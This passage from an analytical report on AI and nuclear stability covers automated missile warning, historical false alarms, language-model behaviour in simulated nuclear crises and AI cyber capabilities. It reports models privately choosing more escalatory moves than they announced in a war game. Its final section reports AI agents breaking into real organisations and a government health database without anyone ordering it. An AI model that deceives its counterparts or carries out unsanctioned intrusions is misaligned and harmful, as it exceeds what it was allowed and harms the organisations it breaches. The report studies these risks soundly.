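| India | Retired officers and academics debate AI in nuclear command | Some analysts think India is building the ability to launch on warning, and it has reportedly discussed buying Russian long-range radars |
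| Pakistan | It endorsed a 2024 international document on human control | Very short warning times give it a motive to automate |

The last inference is based on India's cruise missile attack on Pakistan in May 2025, in which one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. We can reasonably infer that Pakistan would want faster analysis, but this doesn't show that it has built an AI system to do this.

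### How errors arise and get past people

States launch satellites and test missiles often, so a warning model can learn to recognise exhaust plumes from real examples. The shortage of real data that Waslekar and colleagues pointed out concerns attacks and nuclear crises. Su and colleagues say this shortage leads to reliance on language models, which have their own problems in simulated crises. A warning system might therefore be very good at detecting a missile but have almost no basis for judging whether a war has begun, and officers who trust it to detect missiles may also trust its judgement about war.

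When such a system is wrong, its users may have no way to see why. An officer can ask a colleague which radar return looked suspicious, but can only check an opaque model's answer against another source, which takes time. Engineers can build models that are easier to interpret, but Saltini says these currently perform worse.

The input may also be wrong. An adversary could poison the training data, as the Normandy paper warned, or deceive the sensors during operation. Allies share warning data, and Hays points out that AI could spread a false alarm through such a network if someone manipulated a shared stream. An intruder could manipulate the stream, but sensors can also produce misleading data when working normally.

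Automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's output is more reliable than a human's, weakens human review as the last check on a false warning. The workshop participants discussed a considerable body of research on this bias. Some people follow a machine's instructions even when they can see reasons not to. Staff can also lose skills if they rarely have to judge raw data. It is less clear how strongly these findings apply to trained warning officers, whose job is partly to doubt the alarm. Saltini also describes the opposite problem, in which an officer who has seen a program fail several times trusts it too little and might dismiss a correct warning.

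AI could lengthen or shorten the time leaders have for judgement. If software detects an attack a minute sooner and nothing else changes, the leader has another minute to think. Some workshop participants welcomed this. Others feared that AI analysis would encourage quicker decisions and raise the tempo of a conflict, leaving leaders with less time than before. A rival's faster weapons or planning could also eliminate the extra minute.

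### Choosing from what the machine selected

A leader can have full legal control over nuclear weapons and still depend on software for nearly everything that enters the decision. The following sequence is invented, but each step uses a task that analysts have discussed for AI:

1. During a rival's military exercise, a satellite records an unusual flash. A model labels it a missile launch with high confidence.
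2. A second program combines that label with reports of troop movements and rates an attack as probable. It discards an ambiguous radar reading as noise.
3. An officer sees the rating but not the discarded reading. With a few minutes left, the officer passes the assessment on.
4. A planning tool ranks three responses by speed and expected damage. Waiting for another radar is not among them.
5. The leader chooses one of the three.

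A human made the decision, and the people at steps three and five could have stopped it, but neither knew there was a reason to. Kimball worries that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a menu of options like this one, leaving out more creative, human solutions.

Leaders have always depended on their staff to select the information they see. Depending on AI for this is different partly because a leader can question an adviser, and because several advisers are unlikely to make the same mistake at once, while several copies of a program probably will. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, includes the role of humans and the danger of AI becoming a single point of failure among the factors that determine whether a new AI application affects nuclear risk.

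This also affects how reassuring promises of human control should be. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) cites the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch. A launch in the invented sequence would arguably comply with that principle. Cotton's formula is broader because it includes actions critical to informing the decision. It would cover the discarded radar reading if Strategic Command counted filtering sensor data as critical, but Cotton did not list the actions that count.

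### What an alarm is worth

Even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose, hypothetically, that a system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 hours without an attack, and that the chance of an attack in any given hour is 1 in a million. On average, there would be a little under one false alarm a year and one attack about every 114 years.

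Over 100 million periods there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of its roughly 10,100 alarms, or about 1%, would be real.

Now suppose a crisis has convinced leaders that the chance of an attack in this period is 1 in 1,000. By the same calculation, the same alarm looks about 91% certain. In symbols, if *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then:

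chance of attack, given an alarm = (*p* × *d*) / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The sensor evidence is the same in both cases, so the whole difference between 1% and 91% comes from what the leaders believed beforehand. That belief may be correct, since attacks are more likely in some crises. But if it came from a misread exercise or a fabricated video, a false alarm will seem to confirm it.

AI can make this worse through double counting. Suppose a threat-assessment program raises its estimate of the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000, partly because of satellite data. If leaders then treat the satellite alarm from that data as new evidence, they count the same observation twice. This error is hard to notice if the program does not show how it reached its estimate.

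A second sensor is the best protection, as long as its errors are independent of the first sensor's. In the next table, the second sensor has the same invented accuracy as the first.

| Believed chance before the alarm | After one alarm | If the second sensor detects nothing | If the second sensor agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 1% | over 99.9% |
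| 1 in 1,000 | 91% | 9% | over 99.9% |

If a second sensor detects nothing, even leaders who expect an attack should lower their estimate of its probability from 91% to 9%. But if one AI model interprets both sensors and always makes the same mistake on both, a second alarm adds no information. In calm conditions, the true chance of an attack after both alarms is then still about 1%, while leaders who think the alarms are independent will calculate 99%. Real systems would fall somewhere between complete independence and complete dependence, and each sensor's accuracy would not show where.

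Engineers also have to choose how sensitive to make the system. Su and colleagues mention fear of missed attacks (false negatives) as a reason for states to adopt AI faster. A state that worries about a stealthy first strike might accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. If detection rose from 99% to 99.9% and false alarms became ten times as common, only about 0.1% of alarms in calm conditions would be real.

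### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

None of the three best-known false alarms involved machine learning, but in each of them a computer presented an attack that was not happening.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. So did screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Test data simulating an attack had got into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes. Studying the screens more closely might not have helped, because engineers had designed the test to look like a real attack. The officers needed data that had not passed through the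 faulty part of the system.

On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers became suspicious because the numbers changed erratically and the displays differed between command posts. The sensors had detected no missiles. Engineers traced the fault to a cheap computer chip in the communications equipment. The equipment constantly sent test messages that gave the number of incoming missiles as zero, and the failing chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. The fault recurred three days later.

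The 1983 false alarm came from the sensors themselves. On 26 September, the Soviet Union's new Oko satellite system, which Su and colleagues describe as partially automated, reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. US-Soviet relations were very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that he did not trust the new system and expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars did not confirm the launches. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected from high clouds looked like missile exhaust.

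Petrov's reasoning was an informal version of the calculation above. He considered how likely a real attack was to look like this and how likely the system was to be wrong. Software could take both into account, but only if its designers had thought of them or its training data contained similar cases. Petrov's role is sometimes exaggerated, since he had no authority to launch anything and others would have had to believe the warning too.

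People and independent sensors stopped all three errors, but that doesn't show how often these checks would work, because if a false alarm had caused a nuclear war, probably no historians would have survived to record it. None of the three occurred during a direct military confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis, when officers might have been more likely to believe the warning.

### The case for AI in warning

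The same history supports the use of better software. In 1979 and 1980 the screens did not match the sensor data, and a simple program that compared the two could have flagged the mismatch within seconds. In 1983 the satellites mistook sunlight for missiles, one of the errors that current American research aims to prevent. Some workshop participants also thought AI could offset human bias with a more balanced analysis.

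Sensor data is also growing beyond what people can examine. Correll, then Strategic Command's deputy commander, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he expected a wider range of sensors to make warnings more accurate. People or software must combine that data, and overloaded analysts might miss the reading that exposes a false alarm. NTI considers AI in decision support and communications relatively low in risk and probably stabilising, but wants more research on both. The FAS participants were more worried about decision support. NTI and the participants may have had different tools in mind, since the term covers both a program that sorts reports and one that recommends a strike.

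The evidence for these benefits is mostly reasoning about what the software could do, plus the experiments with missile tracking and sensor data. Public accounts do not include false-alarm rates with and without AI, so nobody outside the programmes can check the size of any improvement. Automated plume recognition has been in service since the 1970s, which shows that automation and human checks can work together for decades. It is weaker evidence about deep learning, which fails in different ways.

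If AI reduced false alarms, leaders would be more likely to believe those that remained. Cutting the false-alarm rate in the example tenfold would raise the chance that an alarm in calm conditions was real from 1% to about 9%. Leaders who already expected an attack would be 99% sure that an alarm was real, up from 91%. The risk of a mistaken launch would still fall unless leaders became more than ten times as likely to act on each false alarm. The change seems worthwhile if leaders would rarely launch on a warning, but the size of the gain depends on how likely they are to do so, and Barrett and colleagues found almost no evidence about that probability.

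Saltini thinks AI is most useful in narrow tasks where other systems and people can catch its errors. A program that alerts officers when radar and satellite data disagree fits that description, provided the officers can still see the data themselves. FAS also recommends that, before adopting AI, decision-makers compare it with other ways to get the same benefit. Changes in military doctrine, for example, might give leaders more time to decide at less risk, and FAS calls the assumption that AI is the better way "untested".

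## What do language models do in simulated nuclear crises?

Researchers can test language models by describing an invented nuclear crisis and recording what the models recommend. These experiments mainly concern the use of AI for decision support. Most of the figures come from two 2026 studies. Models chose to use a nuclear weapon less than 2% of the time when they answered single questions, but when they played whole games against each other, the published figure for nuclear use was 95% of games. Much of the gap comes from how the researchers set up the crises and what they counted.

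### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese developers on 151 invented scenarios. Two specialists in international relations wrote the scenarios, drawing on scholarship about past crises and leaving out details that would identify a particular case. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The other 75 concern arms control, efforts to stop another state's nuclear programme, and decisions about whether to start one.

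In an escalation scenario, the model advises a named state and picks one of five options: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, or the use of nuclear force. The prompts vary the state, and some add sentences that raise the pressure. There were 9,514 prompts across all four subjects, and each model answered every prompt five times with the options in random order. No answer counted as correct. The main measure is the share of escalation answers in which the model chose to threaten or use nuclear force.

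That share ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Claude never chose to use nuclear weapons. Gemini did so most often, in 1.9% of its answers, although it was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. GLM and Gemini refused about 70% of the time. These refusals partly reflect the format, which offered only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate". When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the arms-control prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met.

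The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

| Model | All five answers the same | Nuclear and non-nuclear answers mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
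| GLM | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |

If a model picks a nuclear option one time in five, an officer in a headquarters who asks it five times has a 67% chance of getting that advice at least once. Anyone who wants support for a nuclear threat could therefore keep asking until the model gives it. A more consistent model is not necessarily more restrained, though, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

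### Sensitivity to the state, the wording and the language

The share of nuclear options depended more on which state the models advised than on added pressure. Averaged across the models, it was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was at stake and a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response raised the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The added sentences made no significant difference for the other five models.

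The differences between states could reflect accurate knowledge of nuclear doctrine or prejudice about which states behave recklessly, and the experiment can't separate the two. Some governments do threaten early nuclear use, and in a sample that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of the answers advising China mentioned its no-first-use policy.

The language in which a model reasons can also affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a game in which only one side has nuclear weapons, a launch destroys the other side, and retaliation is impossible. Launching is therefore always the winning move. Touchent kept the situation the same and varied the language in which the models reasoned. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in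 English. This difference is hard to attribute to strategic judgement, because the strategic problem was the same in both languages.

### A tournament between three models

The 95% figure comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

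On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then announced a move publicly and chose one privately. The announced and chosen moves did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to an attack on the enemy's cities. The models were given descriptions of these options in words, without the numbers Payne used to score them.

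Payne reports that models launched tactical nuclear strikes, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95% of games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. Three games reached full-scale nuclear war. No model chose any of the eight concessions.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. It lost all four of its games against other models when the scenario had no deadline, and won six of eight when there was a deadline. It crossed Payne's threshold for tactical use in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. These results are a good reason to test models under time pressure, but they don't prove that the deadline caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, including an imminent nuclear attack and the overthrow of the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline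 from the effect of the story.

Payne also describes the models as deceptive. Claude's low-level moves matched its announcements 84% of the time, but most of its higher-level moves went further than it had announced. The game's design encouraged deception by requiring both a public and a private move, though Claude was not told to be reliable first and aggressive later.

### What counted as nuclear use

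Payne counted every move with a score of 450 or more as tactical use. Two of the six options in that range are threats.

| Score | Option | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | Limited Nuclear Use | A tactical strike on a military target |
| 575 | Escalatory Nuclear Action | A nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland |
| 725 | Expanded Nuclear Campaign | Several tactical strikes and a threat of strategic ones |
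| 850 | Strategic Nuclear Threat | Targeting major cities and demanding surrender |
| 950 | Final Nuclear Warning | Preparing a strategic strike and offering a last chance |
| 1000 | Strategic Nuclear War | An attack on the capital and population centres |

In one game, Claude justified choosing 850 as applying pressure "while staying below actual nuclear use", but Payne counts that move as use. His tables do not separate threats from strikes. He mentions three occasions on which a state threatened a strategic attack before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the number of games with an actual strike may be somewhat lower than the published figure.

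The 95% figure refers to 20 of 21 games, where a game counted if either side chose nuclear weapons even once. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) repeated the figure as nuclear weapons "used in 95%" of the games, which readers could easily take to mean that models chose nuclear weapons 95% of the time.

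Games averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If every decision carried an independent 10% chance of nuclear use, 96% of games would include at least one use. At a 2% chance, 47% would. Decisions in a game aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a fairly rare choice can appear in nearly every game. According to an online critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, Payne's data show that even the most aggressive model chose options at 450 or above in at most 11% of its moves.

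That critique is mainly about accidents. When a model chose any nuclear-level move, even an announcement, the software had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher, and never with a milder one. Accidents caused two of the three full-scale nuclear wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in the other. Only Gemini chose full-scale war deliberately. An accident could also turn the forward deployment of tactical weapons into a nuclear strike, and according to the critique, the totals include such moves. A crisis simulation should include accidental escalation, but that escalation should not be counted as a model's preference.

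The figures for deterrence are also uncertain. Payne writes that opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level moves, and after 18% of those at 450 or above, which represent actual nuclear use. An appendix gives 14% for the higher group, based on 28 moves. King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, a summary for general readers, applies the 25% figure to tactical nuclear use. All the figures are low, but a few different outcomes would change the estimate for actual use considerably.

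### Did the models escalate, or did the game?

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory move gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and a large enough lead won the game. Strategic threats had their full effect only after one side had crossed the nuclear threshold. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. These rules make the absence of concessions less surprising.

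Some prompts also encouraged nuclear use. In one scenario, the model read that the side that hesitated faced annihilation and that "success requires decisive nuclear action", so a model that attacked was following its briefing. But the rules and prompts can't explain why the models reacted differently. Gemini chose full-scale nuclear war on the fourth turn of one such game, while Claude opened another by returning its forces to their starting positions, noting that the intelligence had significant gaps.

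*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small test in which two analysts from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They avoided war, even after the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use.

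League and Dawson suggest that the escalation may come more from the objective given to the model than from the model itself. They don't claim to have settled this, because they played only a few runs of each version and their game differed from Payne's in more than one way. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately.

Another explanation is the text that models learn from. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Much less has been published about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war early. This explanation is plausible, but it does not show why models trained on much of the same literature behave so differently.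 The explanations could also combine, if an instruction to win leads a model to draw on what it has learned about coercion.

### The 2024 studies and the comparison with experts

Concern about escalation in these games goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). The language models in that study ran invented nations, and most of them escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. They entered arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that rewording a simulated military crisis, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions.

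Later work has confirmed the inconsistency in newer models but weakened the idea that language models have a general tendency to escalate. Besides League and Dawson's result, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports promising early results from two simple interventions that require little expertise. The test used one small model without safety training, in a 14-day war game, so it shows only that simple changes can affect escalation.

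In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. It is the only direct comparison with human experts that both Payne and Jensen and colleagues cite. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that they can be. Changes to the scenario also shifted the models' choices. The scenario had no nuclear options, so the study can't show whether experts would have used fewer nuclear weapons than the models in Payne's tournament.

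The models' rate of nuclear use in Payne's game should be compared with the rate among people playing under the same rules, but Payne had no human players. He calls the models' rate remarkably high by historical standards, but Kennedy and Khrushchev risked millions of real deaths, and players in a game do not. League and Dawson note that war games push human players towards action too. Jensen and colleagues also have no human answers for comparison. They explain that experts disagree so sharply that a fair comparison would need a wide range of them.

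### From the game to a real crisis

The 2026 simulation involved only three models and 21 games, so Nazir and Imtiaz go too far when they write in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that it "proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo", the norm against using nuclear weapons. The benchmark's results also count against this claim, since all eight models almost always avoided nuclear use. However, they threatened it much more readily, and a tool that keeps suggesting nuclear threats could make them seem normal.

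The models may also be responding to an obvious simulation as a game rather than as a real crisis. Touchent found that several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game, and they answered. This shows that their behaviour depends on whether the question looks like fiction, though it doesn't prove that they recognised a test. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues measured whether their models could tell that the crisis was simulated. A model might be more careful if it believed the crisis was real, or less careful in a long military planning task that mentions nuclear weapons only late on.

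These games also leave out institutions that real governments have. In Payne's tournament, one model played the whole leadership, with no general to question an order and no ally to consult. The two sides could exchange public signals but could not negotiate in private. In the benchmark, a model could not ask for more information before answering. These omissions could make models look more dangerous than they would be in use, because people would normally check their advice. But a real headquarters could add other dangers, such as automation bias.

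The results describe how particular models advise or play under particular conditions. To estimate the probability of nuclear war from them, an analyst would also need to know how often officials consult such a model in a crisis, whether its advice differs from what their staff would have said, and how often a leader follows it. There is no public evidence that any language model has authority to launch nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes giving one that role. The benchmark's methods could still help a defence ministry that is considering a language model for decision support. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete product, because its instructions, documents and tools may make it behave differently from the models they tested.

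## How could cyber operations and attacks on satellites raise nuclear risk?

When a state's nuclear and conventional forces share satellites or networks, an attack meant to win a conventional battle can also damage the state's nuclear warning systems or its means of sending nuclear orders. The state then has to judge the attacker's intent, and may mistake the damage for preparation for a nuclear strike.

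### Entanglement in a conventional war

James Acton, who co-directs the Carnegie Endowment's nuclear programme, argued in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) that non-nuclear weapons could increasingly threaten command and intelligence equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces and is located in space or far from any likely battlefield. He uses the term "incidental attacks" for those meant only to weaken the enemy's conventional operations but that also damage its nuclear command.

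Acton (2019), in *For Better or For Worse*, gives four reasons why the risk is growing between the United States and Russia or China:

- Anti-satellite, cyber and precision weapons have improved.
- American nuclear command relies more and more on dual-use equipment, and Russian and Chinese nuclear command probably does too.
- The United States cut back on spare systems after the Cold War to save money.
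- All three militaries are developing plans to attack such equipment in a conventional war.

NATO keeps few troops in the Baltic states and would have to rush in reinforcements if Russia attacked. Acton expects that the United States would then strike command sites deep inside Russia to gain time. Governments could make those strikes less necessary by stationing a larger force in the Baltic states, but this would provoke Russia.

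### From an intrusion to a nuclear alert

For a cyber operation, the sequence might run like this:

1. During a conventional war, one state breaks into a network that carries both conventional orders and nuclear warning data.
2. The network's owner finds the intruder but does not know how long it has been there or what else it has reached.
3. Officials disagree about the purpose. Spying, sabotage of conventional operations and preparation for a nuclear strike may all look the same at this point, and a denial from the other side settles nothing.
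4. Leaders begin to doubt that warnings would reach them, or that their orders would reach the missile crews.
5. They put nuclear forces on alert, allow lower-ranking commanders to launch or, at the extreme, fire first. Their rival sees the preparations and may respond in kind.

The United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might use nuclear weapons in response to non-nuclear attacks on its nuclear command equipment. Acton considers this threat disproportionate and thinks rivals may dismiss it as bluster. In its 2022 nuclear law, North Korea threatens to use nuclear weapons pre-emptively if its leaders judge that a "fatal military attack against important strategic objects" is coming, as Schneider (2026) notes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*.

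Jacquelyn Schneider, who studies war games and technology at Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that the layout of a network affects which kind of disaster is most likely. Separating nuclear networks from conventional ones would reduce entanglement, but it could encourage a first strike if the nuclear network is highly centralised, because an attacker who broke in would know exactly what it had reached and might be confident of disabling it. A network that is both separate and spread over many small parts would be the most resilient, but also the least efficient and the most expensive. Schneider presents these predictions from network theory as hypotheses.

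### How players responded to a weakness in nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) provides some experimental evidence for the last two steps of the sequence, from a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in a territorial dispute with an equal rival. The researchers randomly gave teams a cyber weapon that could stop the rival from launching its nuclear weapons, a matching weakness in their own system, both, or neither. In the first scenario, the rival stirred up an uprising and claimed a border region. In the second, it invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces.

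| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

Fear of losing command did not make teams fire early. Many players on teams that had only the weakness said this fear held them back, in some cases because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Only teams with a cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, and 82% of teams that had the cyber weapon but not the weakness used the cyber weapon in the second scenario. Schneider and colleagues attribute the danger to overconfidence.

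Some vulnerable teams also passed launch authority down to lower commanders, or even automated it, so that the rival could not block retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on nuclear command, even if no nuclear attack had occurred. Under such an order, an intrusion misread as a successful attack could lead directly to a nuclear launch.

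The table is based on a small number of teams. If the groups were about equal in size, 21% is roughly six teams. The researchers also made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be, and they told vulnerable teams who had access to their system. The game therefore tested the fear of losing command, but not the confusion of finding an intruder and having to guess its purpose.

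### Measurements of AI cyber capability

AI agents could make the first step in the sequence much more common. The best public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement in multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was the first to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended network that AISI calls The Last Ones. AISI published its newest results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* on 1 December 2026.

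| Date (2026) | Simulated network | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower, a 7-step attack on industrial controls | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy, a hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |
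| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |

AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy network, which is a harder test partly because its designers did not plant a route for the models to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, which may refer to its fastest run.

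The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI team was responding to the intrusion. The network was small, the goal was narrow, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI still describes its results as a lower bound on what the models can do, because a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve them.

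The pace of progress is also hard to project. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI cyber capability was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially outpaced the faster estimate, but that it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The December results make a single jump less likely.

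OpenAI reached a similar judgement about its own product. In September 2026, *Path to Astra* classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its risk framework. OpenAI had first treated a model as High, the level below, only that February. These are OpenAI's own classifications, but a company has little commercial reason to exaggerate this kind of danger to regulators.

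### Cheap attacks, more attackers and unclear origins

Criminals are already using AI agents to hack companies at low cost. HuffPost Greece (2026), summarising a Reuters investigation, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at over 100 companies. Snorre Fagerland, a security researcher, estimated that the computing cost about $5,000, or roughly $50 per company breached. In some cases the damage was slight. The household-goods maker SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a secondary page with product instructions, a far less sensitive target than a military network.

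Google says Russian-speaking hackers attacked French media, entertainment and education websites in what was probably the first fully automated cyberattack, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Politico story. Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI* reports a similar claim by an Israeli firm about an attack on Taiwan's government. Claims to be first deserve some caution when they come from companies that sell security, but several organisations now describe the same kind of event.

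Su and colleagues warn that AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons could also give technologically limited states, including ones without nuclear weapons, new ways to disrupt a stronger opponent's forces. For cyberattacks, this depends largely on how capable open-weight models are, since anyone can download and run them. In 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in AISI's internal tests. AISI has since found a narrower gap, but it cautions that open-weight models may not match recent jumps in capability as quickly.

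Establishing who carried out a cyberattack is harder when many groups use the same tools. In late 2026, US officials suspected that hackers linked to China had used an AI tool called ARTEX to enter systems connected to several American agencies. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* explains that this is unsettled because ARTEX is open-source, and researchers had found more than 1,600 copies exposed on the internet by early November. The FBI had issued an alert about the tool without publicly connecting it to these breaches or to China. China denies involvement.

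The same alert said that some intruders using ARTEX had gained privileged access in less than three hours. Investigators could need far longer to identify them. But AI tools can also expose their users. Fagerland could watch the Chinese-speaking hacker in real time because the hacker had left the AI platform open to the internet.

### Would more intrusions cause more alarm?

If intrusions become routine, a government should learn less about its rival's plans from each one. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a government finds an intruder in its warning network in 90% of the weeks when a rival is preparing a nuclear strike, and in 10% of ordinary weeks. If the government initially puts the chance of such preparation at 0.1%, finding an intruder should raise its estimate to about 0.9%.

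Now suppose that, because of cheap AI agents, the government finds intruders in 60% of ordinary weeks, six times as many as before. Finding an intruder should then raise the estimate to only about 0.15%, which makes each discovery about a sixth as worrying.

This is a reason to doubt that more cyberattacks must mean more nuclear risk, but it applies only to what an intrusion reveals about intent. An intruder who can block launch orders is dangerous whatever the purpose, and more attempts make it more likely that at least one intruder will get that far. Governments may also adjust too slowly to frequent intrusions and keep treating each one as a rare event, especially during a war. If they adjust too far, they could ignore an intrusion that does precede an attack.

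### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In several cases in 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations although no person had told them to. The agents belonged to the laboratories developing or testing them.

- OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).
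- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest of these had gone undisclosed for at least three months.
- An OpenAI agent entered the database of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during an internal evaluation and gained access to non-public records. HuffPost Greece calls this the first known case of an AI hacking a government network.
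- In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites during the summer, the Associated Press reported.

Laboratories may find it hard to prevent unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents. AISI has published an incident report about such behaviour in one of its own cyber evaluations. AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

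A rival government may have to interpret an intrusion that nobody ordered before anyone can explain it. Suppose the victim in July had been a Chinese company that processes missile-warning data, and Beijing had asked Washington about the intrusion on 14 July. American officials could have honestly said that they had not ordered an attack and knew nothing about one, and the company responsible did not yet know about it either. A channel for reporting incidents between governments would not have helped until someone on the American side knew what had happened, about a week after the attack.

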